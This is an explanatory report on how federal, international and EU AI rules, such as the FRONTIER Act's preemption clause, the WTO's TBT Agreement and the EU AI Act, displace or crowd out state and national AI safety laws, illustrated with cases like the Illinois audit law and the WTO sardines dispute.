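# Do international and federal AI rules displace national and local AI safety law?

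## In what ways can a higher-level AI rule displace a lower-level one?

An AI safety rule made at one level of government can leave less room, or less reason, for rules at the levels below. The best-known form of this is preemption, the principle that valid central law overrides lower-level law that conflicts with it or that it excludes. Crowding out is a wider term that covers any case in which a higher-level rule leaves less lower-level safety law than there would otherwise have been, whether through the courts, the behaviour of companies or the choices of legislators.

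A bill in Congress could displace the audit requirement in a new Illinois law. The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York. It goes further than both by requiring large frontier developers, the biggest of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Seventeen days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 9(b) would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, incident reporting and third-party auditing. (Catastrophic risk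 here means, roughly, a risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.) The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) lists the Illinois statute among the laws the clause targets.

The sponsors' own bill requires an annual audit, so the dispute is over who may require audits and whether a state may ask for more than Congress does. The bill's wording is still changing. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan published a new summary, without the full text, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by December 1.

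### The levels

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, covers the field up to June 2026. With the Illinois signature added, the position in early December was this:

- International: 20 AI companies made voluntary promises in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, while the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO) binds governments but concerns trade measures in general.
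- European Union: the AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and a Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet it.
- United States, federal: there are executive orders and voluntary agreements to test models before release, and no frontier statute.
- National and state: California, New York and Illinois have frontier laws, and EU member states legislate in whatever space the AI Act leaves them.
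- Local: none of the nine frameworks in the CSIS comparison comes from a city or county, but section 9(b) would bind every "political subdivision of a State" too, and so close the subject to them in advance.

Congress is unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 1 panel in Washington where a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needs more oversight but differed on how much authority the federal government should have. The legislator was not confident that Congress could pass such a law within twelve months, and the privacy advocate did not expect it to.

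### Floor and ceiling

How much a central rule displaces lower-level rules depends first on whether it is a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that lower levels may exceed (minimum harmonisation in EU terms), while a ceiling is a limit they may not exceed (maximum or full harmonisation).

Suppose a central law gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, and a state requires the report within 3. If the central deadline is only a floor, the state's rule stands, and a developer that reports within 3 days complies with both laws. If it is also a ceiling, the state's rule falls, and the state may learn of the incident up to 12 days later. The table adds two other states, one with a laxer deadline and one with none.

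| State's own deadline | If 15 days is only a floor | If 15 days is also a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Report due by day 3 | Report due by day 15 |
| 30 days | Report due by day 15 | Report due by day 15 |
| None | Report due by day 15 | Report due by day 15 |

The two designs differ only in the first row. If a state would have required less than the centre, a ceiling removes no protection, and both designs give the state's residents protection that their own legislature did not. The protection lost under a ceiling therefore depends on how many states would have required more than the centre, and how much more.

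These deadlines are close to real ones. A 2026 Utah bill would have allowed 15 days. Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same two deadlines, so displacing the Illinois rule would not make reporting slower, but Illinois might no longer receive the reports. Illinois developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Under the federal bill, the ordinary 72-hour report goes to an official in the Department of Commerce, and a state attorney general receives a copy only after opting in. Because section 9(b) excludes states by subject, it may displace even a state duty that matches the federal one. Much depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define.

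A higher-level rule can also limit lower-level ones without imposing safety duties of its own. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that would have put no federal safety duties in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Floors can be hard to apply because it is easy to tell which of two rules is stricter only when they differ in one respect. A state might require reports within 3 days but only for incidents that injure someone, while the central law allows 15 days but covers every loss of control over a model. Neither rule is clearly more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws meet the standard in Trahan's revision. If courts decide, a state may wait years to learn whether its law survived.

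### The legal route

When a higher-level rule legally displaces a lower-level one, the lower rule is void, or at least unenforceable. If Congress enacted section 9(b) as introduced and the Illinois attorney general then sued a developer for skipping its state audit, the developer would cite the federal statute as a defense, and a court that read the clause as its sponsors do would dismiss the case. The Illinois act would stay on the books, but its audit section would have no effect. The bill preserves other state law, including generally applicable statutes, rules for those who deploy or use AI systems, protections for minors, and rules on the state's own purchases.

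EU law similarly displaces national statutes that conflict with the AI Act. WTO law is weaker because a ruling against a country obliges it to change the measure or face retaliation, but does not itself invalidate the measure.

Central law can add to lower-level power by the same means. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who opts in could sue a developer for breaching the federal reporting and audit duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. Attorneys general in states without any frontier law would gain a power that their legislatures never granted, although a federal suit over the same violations would block or suspend the state's suit. Most states would still have more enforcement than they do now. In Illinois, the bill would replace a duty the state designed itself with a share in enforcing the federal duties.

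### The market route

Companies can make a lower-level rule redundant even though it remains valid. A developer that must publish a safety framework for one large jurisdiction has little reason to write a different one for the next, and people everywhere can read the one it publishes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), similar laws in California, New York and Illinois have already created a de facto national standard, because developers will operate the same models in those states and everywhere else. OpenAI has endorsed this outcome, calling it "reverse federalism", as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes.

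In that example, the pressure comes from three states and falls on the other 47, but a higher-level rule can have the same effect. If the EU's Code of Practice leads a developer to publish its framework worldwide, a legislator in Ohio who proposes to require publication must explain what the bill would add. A state law would give the state's own attorney general something to enforce, and it would still apply if the company later changed its mind or the EU changed its rules. But it is harder to win support for a bill with these benefits than for one that would visibly change what companies do.

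This route is limited by how easily a company can treat places differently. Developers train a model once, so the precautions they take in training apply wherever the model is used. But an incident report goes to a named agency, and a company can send one to Illinois without sending one to Utah. Uniform practice is therefore more likely to make duties about training and publication redundant than it is to make duties to notify redundant.

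Widespread compliance also makes a lower-level law easier to pass. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. That practice overlaps heavily with what companies had promised at Seoul. The voluntary international commitment may have made binding state law easier to pass, but the sequence fits equally well with legislators and companies drawing on the same ideas at the same time, and CSIS itself describes a coevolution of the two.

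### The political route

Legislators may drop a bill because a higher level of government has acted or threatens to. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On February 12, 2026, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a House committee backed the bill unanimously, but it then died in the Senate; Keith writes that Fiefia withdrew it. No federal law blocked the bill, and a letter from an allied administration may have been enough to stop it.

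Federal pressure can also fail to stop state laws, or provoke resistance. The New York Senate approved the state's frontier AI law in June 2025, while Congress was still debating the moratorium. In December 2025 an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off states with "onerous" ones from certain federal broadband funds. Illinois still legislated seven months later. In Utah, Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring his bill back in 2027. A federal floor that expressly left room for stronger state laws could help him, because his opponents would find it harder to argue that the subject should be left to the federal government.

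Lower-level rules can also shape higher-level ones. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft federal bill Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 adopted and expanded the third-party audit, the feature that set the Illinois bill apart. If a federal audit requirement displaces a state's audit law, the state may still have shaped the federal requirement. Crowding out, as used here, refers to the loss of lower-level law, so it can happen even when safety improves overall.

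### Crowding out or a legislature that would not have acted

A claim that a higher-level rule crowded out a lower-level one depends on what would have happened otherwise, and most bills fail even without pressure from a higher level of government. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that favours preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted (under 12 percent). This is a rough baseline because the count covers every kind of AI bill and Congress was debating the moratorium for part of that year. But it is reason enough not to attribute every failed state bill to the federal government.

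States also drop particular duties from bills for local reasons. The New York bill at first required third-party evaluations, but its sponsors removed the requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar duty in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. No federal statute prohibited either requirement. If Congress passed an audit law and Michigan then let its own pending audit bill lapse, the timing would suggest crowding out, but Michigan might have dropped the audit duty anyway, as New York and California did.

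Comparing bills that had similar content and support, in similar legislatures, before the higher-level rule or threat arrived would help separate the two explanations. Crowding out is the better explanation if the bills then stall where the rule or threat applies and pass where it does not, but not if they stall at the same rate in both places. When a rule applies everywhere at once, there is no such comparison group. The next best evidence is that members of one legislature who had committed to vote for a bill turned against it after the rule or threat arrived and gave that as their reason.

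Utah meets this standard only partly. The unanimous committee vote shows that the bill had support in the House, but not that it had a majority in the Senate. A count of how senators intended to vote before February 12 would be better evidence. Connecticut is a poor comparison. Its governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the same trade group had asked him to veto it, but he is a Democrat, the law is of a different type, and the pressure came from industry. Illinois had a frontier bill much closer to Utah's, but a Republican White House has less influence over Illinois Democrats than over Utah Republicans. A better comparison would be another Republican legislature that considered a similar bill without receiving a letter. Fiefia's next attempt will be a weaker comparison because he will by then sit in the Senate himself, in place of the member he beat.

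The effect of displacement is easiest to measure on the legal route, because the displaced statute exists and anyone can read what it required. Even so, the Illinois audits do not begin until January 1, 2028, and the legislature could amend or delay them before then. The effect is hardest to measure on the political route. Counting failed bills overstates it if they would have died anyway, and understates it by missing bills that legislators never drafted because they expected Congress to override them.

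## When do trade law and international standards limit a country's own AI safety rules?

WTO members have accepted limits on the product rules they may write, and international standards help set those limits. The relevant treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), applies to all 166 members. It covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or how companies make it, and standards, which have similar content but are voluntary. It also covers conformity assessment procedures, which are the tests, inspections and certificates that show whether a product complies.

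Governments can decide how much protection they want, but the agreement limits how they provide it. A government whose rule departs from an international standard may have to defend the departure before a WTO panel.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Companies can lawfully ignore a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but governments have less freedom when they regulate the same subject. Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires WTO members to use relevant international standards, "or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for their technical regulations". The duty also covers standards that are close to completion. It does not apply if a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate means of achieving the government's legitimate objective, for instance because of "fundamental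 technological problems". *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) notes that WTO adjudicators had not yet interpreted "fundamental technological problems", so it is unclear whether the immaturity of AI testing would qualify.

Article 2.2 applies whether or not a standard exists. It forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks if the objective is not met. It lists national security, human health and safety, and the prevention of deceptive practices among the legitimate objectives, but other objectives can also qualify. To win, the complaining country normally has to identify a reasonably available alternative that would restrict trade less and achieve as much.

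Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The presumption is rebuttable and narrow. Azevedo reports that the panel in a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco held that, to qualify, a regulation must pursue an objective named in Article 2.2 and be "in accordance with" the standard. Drawing on parts of the standard is enough for Article 2.4 but not for the presumption.

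| Provision | Effect | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2.2 | A regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary | The complaining country must show that it does |
| Article 2.4 | A regulation must use relevant international standards as a basis | The complaining country must show that it does not, and that the standard would be effective and appropriate |
| Article 2.5 | A regulation that follows a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle | The regulating country must show that it meets the conditions, and the complaining country may then rebut the presumption |

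These rules make it safer for a country to copy an international standard than to improve on it. A ministry with few AI specialists might adopt a weak standard unchanged because it would have to justify each addition. The standard would then keep out stronger national rules without any trade dispute, which would be hard to detect from outside the ministry.

### The sardines case

The main ruling on Article 2.4 is *European Communities* (2002), a report by the WTO's Appellate Body on a dispute over tinned sardines. A European regulation of 1989 let companies sell preserved fish as sardines only if it came from *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exported a Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*, and relied on a standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body that belongs to two UN agencies.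 According to the report, the standard covered 21 species and reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European one. Sellers could call the others "X sardines", where X was a country, an area, a species or a common name. A Peruvian exporter could therefore use the name "Peruvian sardines" under the standard but not under the European regulation.

The European Communities (the EU's name in the WTO at the time) argued that Article 2.4 could not apply to a regulation older than the TBT Agreement, which took effect in 1995. The panel rejected this because the regulation was still in force, according to a case summary by Japan's trade ministry, METI (2003), and the Appellate Body agreed. On this reasoning, an AI safety law passed before any relevant international standard exists could be open to challenge once such a standard appears.

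The Europeans also argued that a standard counts only if it was adopted by consensus. The Appellate Body disagreed, as the UN-backed treaty portal InforMEA records. A country may therefore have to use a standard it voted against.

The WTO panel and the Appellate Body disagreed about who had to prove whether the standard was suitable. The panel put this burden on the Europeans because, according to METI's summary, a complaining country is not in a position to know the other government's objectives and would struggle to prove how well a standard serves them. The Appellate Body reversed this finding and required Peru to show both that the Europeans had not used the standard and that it would have been an effective and appropriate means of achieving their objectives.

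Peru won anyway, because the Appellate Body found that it had supplied enough evidence. The Europeans wanted to protect consumers from confusion, but shoppers can tell from the label "Peruvian sardines" that the fish is not the European species. In 2003 the Europeans amended the regulation to allow such names. Placing the burden of proof on Peru did not help them because the standard and the regulation had much the same purpose. The same burden would help a government more if its AI rule had a purpose that the standard did not.

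### Which bodies can write an international standard

The TBT Agreement has no list of approved standards bodies. The Appellate Body addressed this gap in 2012 in US–Tuna II. The United States restricted the label "dolphin-safe" on tuna, and Mexico argued that it should have used the definition developed under a regional agreement on dolphin conservation. The Appellate Body held that this definition was not an international standard because new parties could join the agreement only by invitation (Mondaq, 2012). Mexico's claim under Article 2.4 therefore failed, although the Appellate Body found that the American rule discriminated against Mexican tuna.

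According to *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on the ruling, the Appellate Body checks whether the organisation that issued a standard is recognised, is open to all WTO members, and follows principles such as transparency, impartiality and consensus. Under the sardines ruling, however, a standard can count as international even if it was not adopted by consensus. The organisation need not specialise in standards and may have issued only one.

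Many of the best-known international texts on frontier AI would fail the openness test. Seven countries and the EU wrote the G7 code of conduct for AI developers. The Seoul commitments are promises by companies. A testing protocol agreed among a few governments' AI institutes would also fail unless any WTO member could join. European harmonised standards come from regional bodies, so they too create no duty under Article 2.4 for countries elsewhere. A frontier developer's home government could not use any of these texts to argue that another country's rule is too strict.

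The standards of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are much more likely to count. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was developing 36 more, according to Azevedo. They cover subjects including terminology, risk management, governance and testing. In 2025 the two organisations added ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the bodies that certify companies' management of AI. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had more than 100 AI standards by 2024.

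SC 42's members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and government. In September 2024 the committee, led by the American National Standards Institute, had 40 participating members and 25 observers. Azevedo finds few members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. Countries there could join, so the committee passes the openness test, but they may have to use standards they did little to write. A draft can become an ISO/IEC standard despite objections if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

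The lack of an approved list also encourages governments to choose the forum that suits them. Azevedo reports that China has tried to move work towards the telecommunication union, where it has more influence than in bodies led by companies. The United States has complained for years that European countries dominate ISO. If two open bodies published different standards for testing AI models, a government might be able to base its rules on the stricter one, while a country challenging those rules would argue for the other.

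### A worked case: testing before release

Suppose Brazil banned the release of a frontier model until an accredited laboratory had tested it for dangerous capabilities. A model that gave substantial help in making a biological weapon would fail. Suppose the United States then complained that Brazil should have used ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. An outside body can certify that the company does these things. The standard does not set a capability level above which a model is too dangerous to release.

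The panel would first ask whether the standard is relevant. Brazil would argue that the standard concerns how an organisation works, while its own rule concerns what a product can do. The United States could reply that both aim to control the risks of AI, and that a company following the standard must also plan how to test its systems. The panel might well find parts of the standard relevant.

Brazil would then have to answer the claim that it had not used those parts as a basis. In the sardines case, the Appellate Body held that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts, and the European rule prohibited a label that the standard allowed. But a developer can follow ISO/IEC 42001 and also submit its model for testing. Brazil could strengthen its position by accepting the certificate as proof that a developer meets any internal governance duties and asking for the test separately.

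The dispute would probably depend on whether the management standard could achieve Brazil's objective. Two certified developers might each discover that a new model gives substantial help in making a pathogen. One might withhold the model, while the other documents the risk, accepts it under its own criteria, and releases the model. Both may keep their certificates, because these show that a company manages risk in an orderly way, not that it reaches a particular result. The standard would therefore not stop the release that Brazil wants to prevent. The United States would have to prove that the standard is effective and appropriate, so its claim under Article 2.4 would probably fail. No panel has yet decided such a case.

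Article 2.2 is a greater risk for Brazil. The United States could accept the need for testing but object to Brazil requiring a second test after an American laboratory had done an equivalent one. If Brazil's procedure delayed release by 90 days and found nothing the first test missed, the delay would be hard to defend. Brazil could reduce the risk by accepting foreign results of equal quality and using its own laboratory only for models that nobody else had tested properly.

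Article 2.1's ban on discrimination could also matter. If Brazil has no frontier developers, only foreign companies bear the cost of its rule. That alone does not make Brazil's rule unlawful, but Brazil would have to show that the burden on imports comes from a legitimate distinction, such as how capable a model is. An exemption for a Brazilian company with an equally capable model would be very hard to justify.

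A panel might treat the prohibition on dangerous models in Brazil's law as a technical regulation and the test as a conformity assessment procedure. Article 5.4 similarly requires governments to use international guides for such procedures, but its exception is more generous. It expressly allows a government to depart from a guide for reasons such as national security or human safety, as long as it explains why on request. The presumption in Article 2.5, however, does not cover conformity assessment procedures.

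Brazil's position would weaken if SC 42 published a standard for testing dangerous capabilities. Even if that standard covered cyberattacks but not biology, or allowed developers to run all the tests themselves, it would pursue the same objective as Brazil's law, so Brazil could no longer argue that the standard addressed a different problem. Brazil could still defend its extra tests as necessary for its chosen level of protection, but it would have to argue about the quality of each test.

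### When a model is a service

The TBT Agreement covers trade in goods. A car or a medical device that contains AI is a good, but a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. A separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), governs services and has no equivalent of Article 2.4. Its most demanding duties apply only to sectors that a member has opened by listing them in its schedule. In those sectors, applying international standards helps a government defend its technical rules, but GATS imposes no general duty to use them.

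WTO members' lists of services commitments date largely from the 1990s, so it can be unclear whether a member that opened its market for computer services has also opened it for AI models. WTO panels have interpreted older commitments broadly. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements*, traces their principle of "technological neutrality" to a 2005 ruling on US restrictions on online gambling. The WTO treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which breached US commitments. A rule that lets developers sell once they pass a test is easier to defend than a complete ban.

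Governments have often treated AI rules as if the TBT Agreement applied. In November 2021, the EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee, where members discuss each other's technical rules, and the notification covered systems that are not part of any physical product. Lachmann finds that governments used to object more often that a digital measure fell outside the agreement. South Korea argued in 2003 that a rule on wireless internet platforms belonged under GATS, and China later described one of its notifications as a gesture of goodwill. He finds no such objection in the more recent cases, including the AI Act. This practice makes a panel more likely to apply the TBT Agreement to an online model but does not oblige the panel to do so. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, is more sceptical and argues that existing WTO rules are not suited to governing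 AI.

### Security exceptions

A government might try to avoid all these rules by calling its law a security measure. The WTO treaties on goods and services both let a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. A general concern that future models might help terrorists would be a weak basis for claiming an emergency.

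The TBT Agreement instead lists national security as a legitimate objective in Article 2.2. Lachmann reports that when India argued in 2010 that security rules for telecommunications equipment fell outside the agreement, the United States pointed to that article. On the American reading, a safety law adopted for national security reasons would not be exempt from the agreement, and the government would still have to show, if challenged, that the law restricts trade no more than necessary.

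### What happens when a country complains

Even a clear breach may have few consequences at present. The Appellate Body has not been able to hear cases since 2019 because WTO members failed to agree on new appointments. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. Governments have done this 25 times, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Many other governments have chosen not to appeal so that a ruling can go ahead. The EU, China, Japan and several others have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration. The United States has not joined them, so a dispute over a European or Brazilian rule on American models could easily end without a binding result.

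WTO law has even less effect on the validity of American state laws. The TBT Agreement requires the federal government to take reasonable measures to make states comply. But the 1994 statute in which Congress approved the WTO treaties lets only the federal government ask a court to strike down a state law for breaching them. An AI developer could not use the TBT Agreement as a defense if the Illinois attorney general sued it for skipping its audit. The federal government also has more direct ways to attack state AI laws than suing under the WTO treaties.

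Most disagreements never reach a panel. A government that objects to another country's rule can raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee, often while the rule is still a draft. Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital products up to the summer of 2025, 25 of them since 2020. None had become a formal dispute. China had raised 14 of the 16 concerns directed at the EU.

One of those was about the AI Act. From March 2022, China argued that the draft defined AI systems too broadly, and it later questioned the proposed penalties. It also asked the EU to remove market inspectors' power to see a system's source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and that inspectors would need to give reasons before seeing any code. According to Azevedo, the EU defended the penalties by pointing to its existing data protection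 law.

China eventually stopped asking for a new definition, but the definition in the final Act was still broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU used the exchange to explain its plans and took little from it. Azevedo (2025), in *From transparency to standards*, is more positive and calls the committee a unique forum where members can review national AI rules early. The two assessments are compatible if early review helps exporters prepare but rarely changes a law a government is strongly committed to. Smaller countries may respond differently. Lachmann's cases mostly involve China, the EU and the United States, which are powerful enough to ignore a complaint, so the cases show little about a country that depends on one of the three as an export market.

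### Source-code clauses

Some trade agreements restrict safety inspections more directly than the WTO does. The trans-Pacific trade agreement (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, bars governments from demanding source code as a condition for the sale or use of mass-market software. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects algorithms expressed in source code, but it lets a regulator or court demand the code and algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

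Canada, for example, would probably breach the North American agreement if it required American developers to file their training code before selling a model to the Canadian public. But it could demand a particular developer's code for an investigation if it suspected that the developer had concealed a dangerous flaw. The CPTPP has no express exception of that kind for regulators, although a government could try to rely on its general exceptions. The CPTPP would not protect the American developer in any case, because its source code clause covers only software owned by someone from another member country, and the United States is not a member.

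These clauses need not block pre-release testing, because an inspector can test a model by submitting requests and studying the answers, without seeing any code. It is less clear whether the clauses limit access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because neither agreement mentions them. A developer could argue that the weights carry out an algorithm and deserve the same protection, while a regulator could answer that no programmer wrote them and that they are not source code in the ordinary sense. A country that wants to be able to require access to weights could negotiate an explicit exception for safety testing in its next digital trade agreement.

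The newest agreement on electronic commerce among WTO members avoids the problem by leaving out source code. Azevedo explains that the negotiators could not agree on it. The Mail & Guardian reports that by May 2026, 60 members had accepted the agreement, which also permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. A temporary ban on these duties covered the whole WTO from 1998 until it lapsed in March 2026. Its end lets governments tax digital imports but does not affect their power to set safety rules.

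### Treaties that allow stricter national law

International rules can also leave room for stricter national law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. By that September it had ten signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Under Article 22, nothing in the convention limits a country's ability to grant wider protection, so the convention sets a minimum standard. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and a signature alone does not bind a country to it.

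The convention would leave most frontier safety policy to national governments even where it applies. Its main duties concern public authorities and companies that act for them, and each country has some choice over how to address other companies. Article 22 has no effect on other treaties. If Brazil joined the convention and passed its testing law, Article 22 would prevent anyone from using the convention against that law, but the United States could still bring its complaint under the TBT Agreement.

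Article 38 of the Chicago Convention of 1944 lets a state depart from an international aviation standard if it discloses the difference. The state does not have to prove that the standard is ineffective. A state that considers a different rule necessary must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) immediately. If ICAO amends a standard and a state does not change its own rules to match, the state has 60 days to report the difference. ICAO then informs the other members, so pilots and airlines can find out where national rules vary.

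An AI treaty could borrow this procedure. A country that wanted to test for biological risks beyond the international minimum would file the difference, and developers would know about it before they planned a release. The treaty would still have to settle how countries treat foreign models. The Chicago Convention requires states to recognise another member's certificate of airworthiness if it meets the international minimum, so a state that sets stricter design rules for its own aircraft must generally accept foreign ones that do not follow them. Under the same rule for AI, Brazil could impose extra tests on Brazilian developers but would generally have to admit American models certified in the United States to the international minimum. A country that imports all its frontier models would therefore gain very little from being allowed to set stricter tests.

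## How much room does the EU AI Act leave its member states?

EU member states have less freedom to write their own AI safety law than the WTO leaves its members, because the AI Act applies directly in all 27 states and overrides conflicting national rules. They have very little power to add duties for companies that develop and sell AI systems, but more power over how employers, police forces and public bodies use those systems.

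Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name is a provider, and an organisation that uses the system is a deployer. The Act bans a few practices and sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, school admissions and policing. A separate chapter covers providers of general-purpose models. For most other AI systems, the Act requires at most disclosure.

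### How the Act displaces national law

According to the final wording of the Act's first recital, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *EU UK AI Navigator*, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". A recital explains a law but is not binding by itself, so the Act can displace national law only through its articles and the treaty power behind them.

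That power comes mainly from Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It lets the EU align national laws to improve the internal market, but the Court of Justice held in its Tobacco Advertising judgment that it is not a general power to regulate markets. Member states share this competence but may use it only where the EU has not. Gill-Pedro (2025) concludes in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that EU law now "occupies the field" of AI safety and that national competence is limited.

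The Act's legal basis also makes it hard for the EU to set a minimum standard for a whole field and let states exceed it, as Congress could. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), a commentary on the Commission's first draft, points to the Court's ruling in Philip Morris, a case about tobacco packaging. The Court reasoned that a law based on Article 114 would be unlawful if it let states add stricter rules on the matters it harmonised, because states could then keep goods that met the EU rules off their markets. The commentary also cites a specialist who calls the case law "a mess". The EU can still leave matters out of a law or write exceptions into it.

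Member states also cannot enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce them. The Commission acts through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. If a developer with its European headquarters in Dublin failed to assess whether its new model could help with cyberattacks, the Irish authorities could ask the Commission to act but could not fine the developer under the Act.

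The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, extends this central role. The AI Office now also supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group makes both the model and the system, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include sectors that a specialised national regulator already supervises. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system under its exclusive supervision, the office has four months to say whether it will.

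Exclusive enforcement does not by itself forbid national legislation. France could copy the Illinois audit requirement and have a French agency enforce it, because the agency would be enforcing French law and not the Act. But the French law would probably still fail, because the Act harmonises the rules for placing general-purpose models on the market and does not authorise member states to add an audit requirement.

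### A ceiling wider than the duties

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the 2021 draft could void national rules on AI systems that it barely regulated. The draft covered the marketing and use of all AI systems, which it defined very broadly, while its duties applied to far fewer of them. EU product-safety laws do not usually harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements, but this draft appeared to do so.

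They concluded that the draft fully harmonised the rules for marketing AI systems, so a member state could not make AI developers limit their carbon footprint or make their products accessible to disabled people. This applied even to products that were not high-risk and had no requirements under the draft. The only exception was the narrow derogation in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which needs the Commission's approval.

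The draft AI Act's effect on national rules about the use of AI was less clear. In Philip Morris, the Court had avoided a total ceiling on national rules by relying on the tobacco directive's wording, which harmonised only "certain" aspects of packaging. The draft had no such wording for its whole scope. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore thought France might have to drop its rules on algorithmic transparency in public administration, at least for systems that were not high-risk.

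Even if the draft left rules on use to the states, companies could still challenge those rules under EU free movement law. The Court has treated a Swedish rule that banned jet skis from most waters as a potential barrier to trade, because people do not buy what they can hardly use. Environmental protection could still justify the rule. A state that restricted an AI use would similarly have to show that the restriction was proportionate. The two authors feared a "cliff edge" between high-risk systems, which the EU would regulate, and all other systems, which states could regulate only at constant risk of litigation.

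The final Act partly resolves this by defining AI systems more narrowly, so it displaces fewer rules on ordinary software. It also lets states give workers more protection and restrict biometric identification further. Article 50(6) preserves national transparency duties for deployers, which helps the French rules. But the Act still harmonises the marketing and use of AI systems in general, and recital 1 still refers to both, so the argument about marketing is nearly as strong as before. A state that required companion chatbots to pass a test for encouraging self-harm before sale would probably go beyond what the Act allows, even though the Act's main specific duty for such chatbots is to disclose that they are AI.

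Later scholars mostly agree. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, finds that the Act occupies nearly all of the policy space for AI systems but imposes duties on only a fraction of them. On this view, the Act's main effect is probably to displace national regulation.

Gill-Pedro agrees about providers but argues that the Act leaves member states more room over deployers. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. He reads this duty as a minimum, because the Act does not require public bodies to use AI at all. If a Swedish city may decline to buy a system for ranking welfare applicants, it may also study the system more thoroughly than Article 27 requires and then decline it. He compares such decisions to national rules on how shops sell goods, which the Court generally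 allows if they treat domestic and imported goods equally.

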